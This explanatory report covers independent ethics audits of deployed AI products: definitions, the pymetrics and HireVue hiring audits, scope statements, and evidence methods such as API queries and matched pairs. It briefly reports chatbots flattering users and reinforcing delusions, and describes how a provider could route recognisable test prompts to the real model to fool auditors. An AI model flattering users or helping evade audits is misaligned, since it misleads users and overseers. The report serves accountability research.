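# Independent Ethics Audits of Deployed AI Products: Scope, Methods and Public Code

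## What an independent audit of an AI product is

In an independent audit of an AI product, people outside the company that makes it examine whether it behaves as the company claims or as a stated standard requires. These products already affect people's lives. They include software that ranks job applicants, scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, face analysis, social media feeds and chatbots. The company that builds the product is the developer, and the organisation that uses it on people is the deployer, such as an employer that buys a tool to screen job applicants.

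In a 2026 study, for example, Danaé Metaxa's research group at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude give correct information about abortion law in the United States. As Metaxa explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the group compiled a record of the law in every state, covering different procedures, limits by week of pregnancy and exceptions such as the one for sexual assault. It then collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions that real people might ask and checked them against the record. Accuracy averaged about 78% across the 50 states, reaching 99% in Vermont and falling as low as 44% in North Dakota. It was generally lower in states that restrict abortion more.

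### A verdict against a standard

An audit goes beyond measurement by comparing a product with a reference record of what is expected of it. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", carried out so that somebody can be held accountable for the result. Its survey of the academic literature excluded papers that studied fairness in the abstract, without aiming at accountability. The expectations can range from a loose list of principles to a precise numerical threshold, and they can come from the company itself. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses a definition from an MIT Press book that covers "core claims, expectations, or standards", so a vendor that advertises its tool as unbiased has supplied the standard for its own audit.

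Several activities resemble audits, including evaluations, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as any activities that measure or characterise a system or the organisation running it. Audits contain evaluations, but a benchmark score alone is not a verdict.

An impact assessment is mostly a forecast, and the organisation planning to use the system usually writes it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list several that the law requires. The EU's data protection regulation requires one before high-risk processing of personal data, and Canada gives its federal institutions a questionnaire with 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation.

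Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets set requirements. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes a similar process under the EU's AI Act, in which independent organisations designated by member states check the documentation and development procedures of certain high-risk systems, and conforming systems bear a CE label. An auditor without such authority can report findings but cannot certify the product.

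Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains that people often use "audit", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* makes the same point about legislation, where "audit" may mean a company's self-assessment or a rigorous outside review. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) deliberately uses "assurance" instead of "audit" because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive. A report's label is therefore weak evidence of what its writers did.

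### Who the auditor is

The usual classification goes by the auditor's relation to the company. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, set it out with examples:

- A first-party audit is the work of the company's own staff, such as the machine learning ethics team that Twitter then had.
- A second-party audit is the work of contractors. The consultancy ORCAA examined HireVue, a candidate screening service, on this footing.
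- A third-party audit comes from people with no contract with the company. The news organisation ProPublica analysed risk scores that the firm Northpointe sold to courts, and showed that they wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

Other writers classify auditors differently. Cen and Alur call a hired outsider an "external" auditor, while Birhane and colleagues call the same person "internal" because a contract exists. The disagreement affects how laws are described. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools by an independent auditor. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe this as a mandate for third-party audits, while Cen and Alur list it as external, their term for audits where the audited organisation hires the auditor.

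A wider definition is easier to apply to real cases. Under this definition, an audit is third-party if the people who examine the system against a stated claim or standard neither built it nor use it in their business. The definition doesn't depend on who paid for the audit, but readers still need to know, since most disputes over independence centre on payment. A third-party audit can also be cooperative, meaning that the company willingly gives the auditors inside access.

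### Why the product and not just the model

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A product adds instructions, filters, an interface and settings that the customer chooses, and people act on its outputs. Suppose a résumé scorer gives men and women the same average score in the laboratory, but the men's scores vary more. If an employer sets a high cut-off, a larger share of men than women will pass, which a pre-release test of average scores would not have shown.

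Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, compare AI with aviation, where certification requires independent auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the same level as the fault. For example, a failure that arises from the whole system requires a test of the whole system. AI practice is far from this. They cite a count by other researchers in which more than 57% of responsible AI measures targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

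Diakopoulos considers testing before release particularly necessary for certain high-risk or rare situations, and an auditor who arrives after launch may find harm that has already happened. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about a live product can become misleading "within days or weeks" as the company adjusts the model or the software around it, so an audit of a product in use needs a date and, where possible, a version number.

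### What makes it an ethics audit

An ethics audit examines how a product treats people, covering fairness between groups, privacy, deception, accessibility for disabled users, and harm to users. Some auditors also consider broader effects. *Impact Matters!* (2026) presents a mainly ethics-based method for outsiders to judge AI projects after deployment by their effect on sustainability and the public interest.

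A legal compliance check is narrower than an ethics audit because it covers only what the law requires. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked the chief scientist of pymetrics, a hiring software company, about transgender and intersex applicants, he said that clients have no legal duty to assess the effect on very small groups and that small samples also make this difficult. An ethics auditor can still assess that effect, but would face the same difficulty with samples.

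Lawful conduct can also deserve scrutiny. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) describe YouTube uploaders who in 2012 marked videos with suggestive thumbnails as "responses" to popular topical clips, so that the site would recommend them next. Nobody broke a law and no engineer meant harm. But if the pattern was widespread, the site's recommendations were steering viewers who showed an interest in politics towards something else. Only systematic testing could establish how widespread it was. Sandvig and colleagues raised this possibility but had not measured it.

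Tests for catastrophic risk have a different focus. The "frontier AI audits" that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover the most capable developers as whole companies, including systems they use only internally, and would look at misuse for cyberattacks, theft of models and dangerous unintended behaviour. Brundage and colleagues also list addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, so the two kinds of audit partly overlap. But they exclude companies that only deploy other firms' systems, such as an employer that uses a screening tool.

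### How much the auditor can see

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or the product's source code. Grey-box access falls between the two, and might let the auditor see the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, details of deployment and the company's own test results. It also puts source code in this group, though others count it as white-box. Auditors can also interview staff for evidence about how the company made its decisions.

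Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access. Because the auditor chooses the queries, the responses are certain to show the system's own behaviour. The company keeps its secrets, and the test is comparatively cheap and still works after the company rebuilds the model. Cen and Alur concede that black-box access cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues see more serious limits. Nobody can try all possible inputs, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thought of. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs for the tested cases alone.

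How much an auditor can learn from a product's inputs and outputs depends on the question. They are generally enough to show that a hiring tool passed two groups at different rates. They are much weaker evidence of why the rates differed, and weaker still as evidence that a chatbot will never produce a certain kind of answer.

### The impact ratio, and how auditors publish

The most common metric in hiring audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. If 70% of women and 75% of men pass a screening test, the ratio for women is 70/75, or 0.93. The four-fifths rule, from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. In this example, the ratio would fall below 0.80 if fewer than 60% of women passed. Birhane and colleagues give the rule as an example of a precise audit standard.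 It is also crude, because it doesn't measure whether the people who passed could do the job.

Auditors can help others check a published figure by releasing an audit repository, a public store of the audit's code, data and documentation that keeps every earlier version of each file. Each saved set of changes, called a commit, has a date, an author, a short note and an identifier that the software computes from the contents. Anyone who knows which commit was used for a figure can retrieve the exact code that produced it.

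### From housing tests to algorithms

AI auditing grew out of two older practices, which partly explains the confusion over its terms. The better known is financial auditing, in which the auditor has a right to see the company's financial records. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited statements.

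The other ancestor is the audit study, a field experiment for detecting discrimination in which the people being tested don't know about the test. Sandvig and colleagues trace it to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s, though Mökander puts the first such studies in the 1950s and Metaxa in the 1960s. In the job-market version, researchers send employers fictitious résumés that differ only in the name. Mökander recounts the best-known result, a 2004 finding that résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to draw a callback than those with Black-sounding names.

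In an early software scandal, American Airlines staff arranged the search results in SABRE, the company's reservation system, to favour American's flights. Travel agents used SABRE to book flights on many airlines. The company's president told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 regulators ordered such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

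In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues proposed that researchers audit internet platforms much as economists had audited landlords. They outlined five designs, from reading disclosed code to running automated accounts that imitate users. They noted that an audit of Google's search engine would examine one company, whereas housing audits had estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords without focusing on any one of them. They also expected companies to organise against such audits, especially companies guilty of wrongdoing.

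### How auditors work, in 2022 and now

By 2022, Costanza-Chock and colleagues had identified 438 people in 189 organisations whose work touched on algorithm audits. They interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. About 77% checked accuracy and statistical fairness, but only 51% looked at whether people could report harm.

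Auditors' access varied with their relationship to the company being audited. 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors reported lacking data or technical access, while no first-party auditors did. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that were never made.

In the survey, 82% of auditors supported, in principle, making results or at least some documentation public. But of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Among all respondents, 42% wanted the law to require release of the full code, methods and outcomes, while 39% would have accepted release of key metrics alone.

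These figures come from a small sample in a young field. The percentages for third-party auditors are based on only 11 respondents who identified themselves as such, and most respondents worked in the United States.

The vocabulary has become more settled since then. MIT Press published the book *Auditing AI* in April 2026, and its writers include Sandvig and Karahalios, who wrote the 2014 paper with two others (Matias, 2026, *Book: Auditing AI*). Diakopoulos, writing in November 2026, sorts audits by who does them, what they test for, how and when, and suggests that a product team checking its own work should call the result an evaluation or assurance. He regards an audit as information that regulators, courts or citizens must then use, though they may not. His essay is a guide to practice and contains no new count of auditors, so we can't tell from it whether more of them now publish. Metaxa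 thinks access is getting worse because companies have become less willing to work with researchers and to provide open data.

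## Deciding what an audit covers

The scope of an audit is the set of things its verdict applies to. When a company commissions an audit, it negotiates the scope with the auditor, ideally in a contract that both sign before the testing starts. An auditor who works without the company's permission decides alone. Either way, there are seven things to settle:

1. The product and its version. A vendor may build a separate model for each customer, so the auditor needs to specify which models the audit includes, and as of what date.
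2. The use case. One employer may reject applicants automatically because of a low score, while another uses the score only to decide whose application to read first.
3. The people affected. This determines which groups the auditor compares and whom the auditor interviews.
4. The claim or standard that the product has to meet.
5. The auditor's access, which might stop at the company's documents or extend to its code and data.
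6. The exclusions, meaning anything a reader might expect the audit to cover that it doesn't.
7. The reporting terms, including what the auditor may publish and whether the company can change or delay it.

These decisions affect one another. For example, the auditors of pymetrics, a hiring software company, excluded some recently introduced reasoning games because they had no data from them.

pymetrics and HireVue, which also sells hiring assessments, both paid for outside audits in 2020. Both audits ended in a favourable verdict, and both referred to the four-fifths rule, the 0.8 threshold for impact ratios. But the scopes were so different that the two verdicts mean different things.

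### pymetrics: one claim, five questions

pymetrics screens job applicants with a set of twelve computer games. Some of the employer's best current staff, typically 50 to 100 people, play the games first. pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their play from that of a comparison group, and the model then scores applicants by how closely they resemble the high performers.

Applicants at or above the 70th percentile are usually "Highly Recommended", those between the 50th and 70th are "Recommended", and the rest are "Not Recommended". The choice of cut-off can decide whether a model satisfies the four-fifths rule. Suppose 52% of men and 48% of women score above the 50th percentile, while 34% of men and 26% of women score above the 70th. The impact ratio is 0.92 at the first cut-off but 0.76 at the second, which is below the 0.8 the rule requires. pymetrics claimed that every model it deployed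 had a ratio of at least 0.8 at both cut-offs. Its co-founder Frida Polli told Fortune (2019) that the four-fifths rule was a "minimum standard for avoiding bias".

Four computer scientists at Northeastern University audited this claim in summer 2020. They wrote a final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), and then a conference paper together with pymetrics staff, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). They divided the claim into five questions:

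1. Does the code do what the documentation describes? The auditors read the code and found that it calculated the impact ratio correctly for seven groups, two by gender and five by race or ethnicity. These are the categories that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) uses.
2. Do the models use gender or race as an input? They didn't, and the training data contained no obvious stand-ins such as zip codes.
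3. Could a client get a biased model past the checks? The auditors imitated a dishonest employer, for example by supplying data in which white men were over-represented. Every route through the code still led to the fairness test.
4. Could a pymetrics employee release an untested model? Nothing in the software prevented it. pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.
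5. Could the way pymetrics prepares its data make the fairness test misleading? The auditors found a possible problem, but it didn't change the result.

The possible problem was how pymetrics handled missing data. Some players skip a game or lose their connection, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median value for all players. Black players tended to have more gaps, so this method could have misrepresented them in particular. To check, the auditors took 8,120 players with complete records, deleted some of the values and tried seven methods of filling them in. The median method did worst. But when the auditors repeated the fairness test using better methods to fill the gaps, the model still passed at every cut-off up to 80, including both of pymetrics' cut-offs.

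The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to a long list of exclusions. By agreement with the company, they didn't question its choice of the four-fifths rule or the EEOC's categories, and they didn't test combined groups such as Black men or Asian women. pymetrics had been interested in combined groups, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators didn't recognise could have led to a legal dispute. The law can change what an audit should cover. In January 2023, HireVue (2023) announced an audit by DCI Consulting Group that would include combined race and gender groups, in line with New York City's bias audit law.

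The auditors also didn't examine whether the games predict who will do a job well. A lottery would satisfy the four-fifths rule too, given enough applicants, so passing isn't evidence that pymetrics finds good employees. pymetrics had shown the auditors confidential results on this question, and the auditors urged the company to publish them.

The audit also excluded the product in use, covering only the tests that pymetrics ran before it released a model. The company said that it tested models again on real applicants and withdrew any that failed, but the auditors didn't check this. The tests before release used data from past players who had volunteered their gender and race, and the auditors couldn't directly establish that these players resembled future applicants.

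### How the Northeastern team protected its independence

In March 2020, Northeastern and pymetrics signed a contract that set the audit's scope. pymetrics paid through a grant to the university. All the money arrived before the auditors delivered their findings, so the company couldn't withhold payment after a bad result. The auditors had considered working for free, but worried that this would exploit the graduate students involved and set a precedent that only well-funded people could follow.

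pymetrics knew which part of its product the auditors would examine but not which tests they would run. When they needed technical help or extra data, they didn't explain why. They could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems, and they had the final say over the text. Their web page *Algorithm Audits* provides the contract, the budget and a non-compete agreement in which Christo Wilson, the lead auditor, promised not to work for pymetrics' competitors.

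The company still had some control over the evidence. It kept its code, data and internal manuals confidential, and the public version of the final report omits a section on how pymetrics trains its models. The auditors worked with eight notebooks, the files that pymetrics' data scientists use to build models. One was a blank template and seven came from client projects. pymetrics chose five of those seven at random, and only one of the seven came with its data. The auditors assumed that the material matched the live system and, as a check, watched an employee train and release a model.

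Four of the conference paper's eight authors, including Polli, worked for pymetrics. Wilson and colleagues explain in a footnote that the company's staff contributed to the background, design and discussion but didn't write or alter the audit's methods or results. The Northeastern team wrote the final report alone, so readers can compare it with the paper.

Both documents give the same verdict, but one passage in the joint paper is a little more favorable to pymetrics than the auditors' own final report. According to the joint paper, the auditors found no alternative model that outperformed pymetrics' original in fairness or predictive performance. In the final report, one alternative was clearly fairer at a cut-off of 80, although it identified fewer of the known high performers (68%, against 75% for the original). Another was about as fair as the original and identified slightly more of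 them (77%). These differences are small and don't affect the pass, and the auditors warned that they might not hold for other data.

### HireVue: asking who could be harmed

ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, took a more open-ended approach to auditing HireVue's software, which scores applicants on their recorded interview answers and on how they play psychometric games. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes ORCAA's audit of one use of the software, ready-made assessments for early-career and campus hiring. These assessments score each candidate in eight areas, such as adaptability and problem solving. The highest-ranked candidates go on to an interview, the lowest-ranked are rejected, and a human reviewer considers the rest.

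ORCAA began by reading HireVue's documents. It then interviewed HireVue's staff, one of its clients, a researcher on AI fairness, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It asked them how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. ORCAA arranged the answers in an "ethical matrix", a grid of stakeholder groups and their concerns. It went through the grid with HireVue to find the concerns that would be a "dealbreaker" for someone. Finally, it listed the steps HireVue planned to take to address each one.

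With this method, the people affected help decide what the audit covers, although ORCAA and HireVue set the priorities. This approach can reveal problems that a test of the company's own claim would miss. For instance, some stakeholders worried about candidates who can't or don't want to take the assessment. An impact ratio leaves these people out because it compares pass rates only among those who were scored. HireVue then checked its past data and found signs that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment after starting it.

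Another finding was that the software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score, and that the rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue had introduced this practice for videos with too little content, such as inaudible or very short ones, because it feared that automatic scoring might disadvantage some groups. It traced much of the difference in rates to very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then let the software score them, which closed the gap.

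However, closing the gap doesn't show that the affected candidates are better off. They used to get a human reviewer and now get an automatic score, and ORCAA didn't report how those scores compare with the ones human reviewers would have given. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's statements about which fixes were complete, and said so in the report.

ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", based on much less technical evidence than the Northeastern team had. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said the company hadn't limited ORCAA's access. But ORCAA didn't examine the code or the training data.

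The two companies also applied the four-fifths rule differently. pymetrics' policy was not to deploy any model with a ratio below 0.8. HireVue withheld an assessment only if the gap between groups was both large and statistically significant. If the ratio was slightly below 0.8 and other measures were reassuring, HireVue treated the evidence as inconclusive and could still release the assessment, with advice not to use it to reject candidates.

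### Narrow scopes and broad endorsements

HireVue announced the result in a January 2021 press release. ORCAA had written that "the assessments" work as advertised, meaning the ready-made ones it had examined. HireVue (2021) changed this to "[HireVue] assessments", which could mean all of them. HireVue did mention that the audit concerned an assessment for early-career candidates, but called this a "representative use case", whereas ORCAA had described it as "not necessarily common or representative".

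Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution criticised the announcement in a Fast Company article, which Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. In his view, HireVue had used a narrow audit to suggest that its many assessments were free of bias. The audit hadn't tested facial analysis or predictions of job performance, the features that had drawn most of the criticism. ORCAA recorded that HireVue was already phasing out facial analysis, but didn't test it. Assessments that predict job performance for a particular client were outside the audit's scope.

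ORCAA stated these limits on the first page of its report, where it wrote that the audit was not comprehensive and that the findings applied only to the use it had considered. That is a good defence against the charge that ORCAA misled anyone, but few people were likely to see the caveats. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* noted that readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page document. Engler had agreed not to share it and so couldn't quote the relevant passages, while HireVue could quote the favourable sentence to everyone. ORCAA also went beyond its own scope at the end of the report, where it wrote that seeking an audit voluntarily is evidence that HireVue cares about fairness.

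It remains unclear who chose the narrow scope. Engler, who had read the report, wrote that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. O'Neil said that she couldn't comment. In Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said that only about 20% of customers used the predictive scoring, and the audit covered just one kind of assessment that used it.

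Engler compared the two audits in a longer Brookings paper, *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, and considered the pymetrics audit much more thorough. He proposed that auditors examine a representative sample of models, have direct access to some combination of data, code and trained models, be paid before they deliver results, and generally not assume that the company is acting in good faith. He thought the HireVue audit might count only as a "case study or review" by these criteria. The pymetrics audit meets most of the criteria but not the last. Engler also objected that it disclosed no bias statistics for finished models, although the auditors did plot the ratios for one model and left them out only for the other client projects.

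Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI audit organisation ForHumanity, was harsher. In *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (HR Brew, 2022), he said that neither report was an audit and that both were "a consulting gig", because the field had no common standards. This seems too harsh on the pymetrics audit, which tested a specific claim that could have proved false. It is a fairer description of the HireVue audit, which ORCAA itself called "an extended conversation".

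Still, ORCAA's interviews brought up problems that the Northeastern team would not have found with its five questions. A better audit would start with interviews to find out what could go wrong, then test the most serious concerns on the company's data.

### A standard scope for every system

Audits are hard to compare when each auditor and company negotiate their own scope. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Rachel Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University propose a standard scope. Their assessor examines the whole life of a system, from the decision to build it to monitoring after release. The assessor interviews people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities affected, and collects the data, code, models and documentation. The assessor then uses a detailed table of criteria to mark each topic from 1 to 4, with separate marks for how the team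 worked and for the results.

The whole system also gets a rating from 1 to 4. It gets a 1, meaning inadequate access, if lack of access prevents the assessor from judging even one topic. A company would find it harder to leave this rating out of a press release than to leave out a caveat.

The overall rating is crude because a single lowest mark, even for poor record-keeping, limits the whole system to a 2, which is below baseline industry expectations. A reader who sees only the 2 can't tell whether the system treated people unfairly or its developers kept poor records. The reader needs the marks for each topic, in the full report, to find out.

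Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems, a private company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people, none of whom represented the communities affected. The interviews still revealed problems, including that the company had built its tool partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible.

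But neither system was in regular use. The company had already abandoned its tool, and the agency was still testing its own. The researchers also collected no data, performance figures or documentation, so they tested only the interview-based part of the method. Under their rule, both systems would apparently have received a 1.

Six experts reviewed the framework and mostly found it sound, though one thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI. Another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such an assessment. The accounting firm PwC sponsored the university centre that helped fund the research, and firms like it could end up carrying out these assessments.

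Kim and colleagues also provide a template for the final report. The assessor fills in the system, the date, the people interviewed and the material reviewed. The template makes clear that the organisation is responsible for supplying the information and the assessor for judging it. However, it has no place to list exclusions or state who paid.

### What a scope statement has to contain

A scope statement should cover all seven points from the start of this section, in enough detail for a reader to know what a "pass" means:

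- Product: the date or version, how many models the auditor examined and out of how many, and who selected them.
- Use case: what happens to a person as a result of the score, and at what cut-off.
- People: the groups that the auditor compared, and any that the auditor left out.
- Standard: a claim that could turn out to be false, including any numerical threshold, and who chose it.
- Access: for each finding, whether the auditor tested it, read about it in the company's documents or took the company's word for it.
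- Exclusions: above all, the things that readers would otherwise assume the audit had covered, such as whether a hiring test predicts job performance.
- Reporting: who paid, who wrote the report and what the company could remove from it.

Companies are likely to quote only one sentence of an audit, as HireVue did, so the auditor should put the most important limits in the same sentence as the verdict. For pymetrics, that sentence could read: "In summer 2020, pymetrics' standard process for building models included reasonable safeguards to ensure that each model met the four-fifths rule for gender and for race, considered separately, when tested on past players, but we did not test the results for real applicants or whether the games predict job performance."

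## Collecting evidence from a live product, and what the law permits

pymetrics gave its auditors code and data. Most outside auditors get neither and have to work from what the product shows its users. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits that found only one in which the researchers had read source code. The review evidently didn't count the pymetrics audit, but two in 176 would still be very few.

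Without the company's help, an auditor can send scripted queries to a developer interface, compare matched pairs of inputs, scrape web pages, run automated accounts, collect data from volunteers or request public records. Auditors often combine these methods.

### Scripted queries to a developer interface

An application programming interface (API) lets software developers send requests to a model from their own programs. An auditor can use a script to send a list of questions through the API and save the answers as text, then check them against a record of correct answers. This method is cheap and fast, and it can show how often a model gets a fact wrong or declines to answer. The auditor can also repeat each question to see how much the answers vary.

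Most people use a product such as the ChatGPT or Claude app rather than the API. In the app, the company adds standing instructions (the system prompt), filters, web search and memory of earlier conversations. An error rate measured through the API may be too high or too low for the product.

This became a public dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Dewey Digital took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resembled what voters type. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

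Gardner (2026), the nonprofit's founder, reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

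NPR covered the study a week later in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson objected that the nonprofit had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable. Gardner's release doesn't mention the API.

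The objection is plausible. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes what the Claude.ai website adds to the model. The system prompt includes an instruction to be politically neutral, and a banner directs people who ask about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Web search matters most for deadlines, because the model's knowledge stops at a fixed date. In Anthropic's tests on more than 600 midterm questions, two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time when search was available. Developers who use the API have to switch search on.

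Dewey Digital's data contain about ten citations per answer, so search was probably active for most of the products. This average doesn't show whether it was active for Claude. The nonprofit could settle much of the dispute by publishing its comparison, including the questions and settings. Even if the wording is similar, the two experiences could still differ because a website user might also see the banner.

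### How much the API and the product differ

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison systematically, though not with voting questions, in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the ordinary web page. They sent the two copies of each prompt within seconds of each other and ran every prompt five times. The prompts came from nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery.

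On average, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher in accuracy than the product. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both ran through the API. Wang and colleagues tried to make the API imitate the product by adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the settings, but this didn't reliably close the gap. They couldn't confirm that the API and the product used exactly the same model, because the companies don't disclose this.

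On average, the API made the products look better than they were, the opposite of what Anthropic suggested. The difference is also far too small to turn an error rate of one in ten into one in three. However, Wang and colleagues had switched off web search, or told the model not to use it, so their result is weak evidence about questions that depend on current information.

The gap between the API and the chat interface can be much larger for safety behaviour. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusional and conspiratorial thinking. A second AI model played a troubled user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat interface. The chat version referred the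 user to outside help 40 times as often as the API version.

The pattern reversed with ChatGPT-5, whose chat interface behaved somewhat worse than the API, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction to API results. The same API endpoint's behaviour also reversed when Kirgis and colleagues retested it two months later. The study had only 14 conversations in each condition, and its two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours). But OpenAI offers these endpoints so that developers can evaluate the chat models, so the differences are hard to dismiss.

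Companies have raised the same objection before. In 2024, testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of the answers from several models as inaccurate, including an answer from Meta's Llama 2 that Californians can vote by text message. Meta called the analysis "meaningless". Proof News had tested the models through APIs and conceded that web chatbots might answer differently.

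The two routes may also be becoming less alike. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) describes a health mode in ChatGPT that starts automatically when someone asks a personal health question and can draw on the user's medical records. An auditor who sends the same question through the API doesn't test that mode.

An API provider may also be serving a different model from the one it names, such as a compressed version to save money. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a check for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the provider and many from a trusted copy of the model, and finds where the provider's answer ranks among the others. If the models are the same, the rank is equally likely to fall anywhere from lowest to highest, so if the ranks cluster over many prompts, the provider is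 probably running a different model.

The check uses ordinary-looking questions because a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model. The check doesn't work for closed models such as Claude or ChatGPT, because the auditor has no trusted copy to compare with the live product.

### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair test, as in the older résumé experiments, the auditor sends two inputs that are the same except for one trait, then compares the decisions or answers that come back. A consistent difference over many pairs is strong evidence that the trait, or something closely tied to it, affects the result. Auditors can run the test through an API, a website or the post.

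The voting study included a simple version. From September, Dewey Digital asked four questions in both English and Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The chatbots refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English. This shows that Spanish speakers got less help, which is enough to justify a complaint. It doesn't show whether the cause was a stricter filter, technical errors or a lack of Spanish sources.

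Pairs can also vary the viewpoint. Wang and colleagues used posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, and paired each with a version that reverses the moral situation. A chatbot that sides with the writer in both versions is agreeing with whoever asks.

The main difficulty is changing only one thing. A name that suggests an applicant's race may also suggest age or social class. Some pairs look unnatural, and the product may respond to that. An auditor can also leave out half of the pair. The voting study asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates but, by Gardner's description, not on Republicans, so those questions can't show whether the chatbots treated the two parties alike.

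### Scraping

Scraping means using a program to load web pages and save their contents. The auditor supplies a list of pages or searches and gets a copy of what the site showed at that moment. This suits questions about large numbers of existing items, such as job adverts, prices or search results. In a 2017 study of the freelance marketplaces TaskRabbit and Fiverr, researchers collected about 13,500 worker profiles and found that workers' apparent gender and race were associated with the reviews they received.

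Scraping shows a pattern, but the auditor doesn't control the inputs. Workers who differ in race may also differ in experience, location or price, and the profiles may not record all of these. Scrapers also miss anything behind a login, and websites often change their layout or block automated visitors.

Scraping a chatbot's website avoids the API problem but is slow. Wang and colleagues built an open-source tool that types prompts into the real website and saves the replies. They limited it to 150 queries every three hours to respect the providers' limits and avoid triggering bot detection. They also cut six of their tests from 28,659 items to 858. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants paste each message into ChatGPT by hand.

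### Sock-puppet accounts

Sock-puppet accounts are automated accounts that imitate users. The auditor gives each account an age, location or click history, then records what the product shows it. If two accounts differ only in their click history, different feeds are evidence of personalisation. Researchers have used this method particularly on social media feeds, including in a TikTok study that others later repeated.

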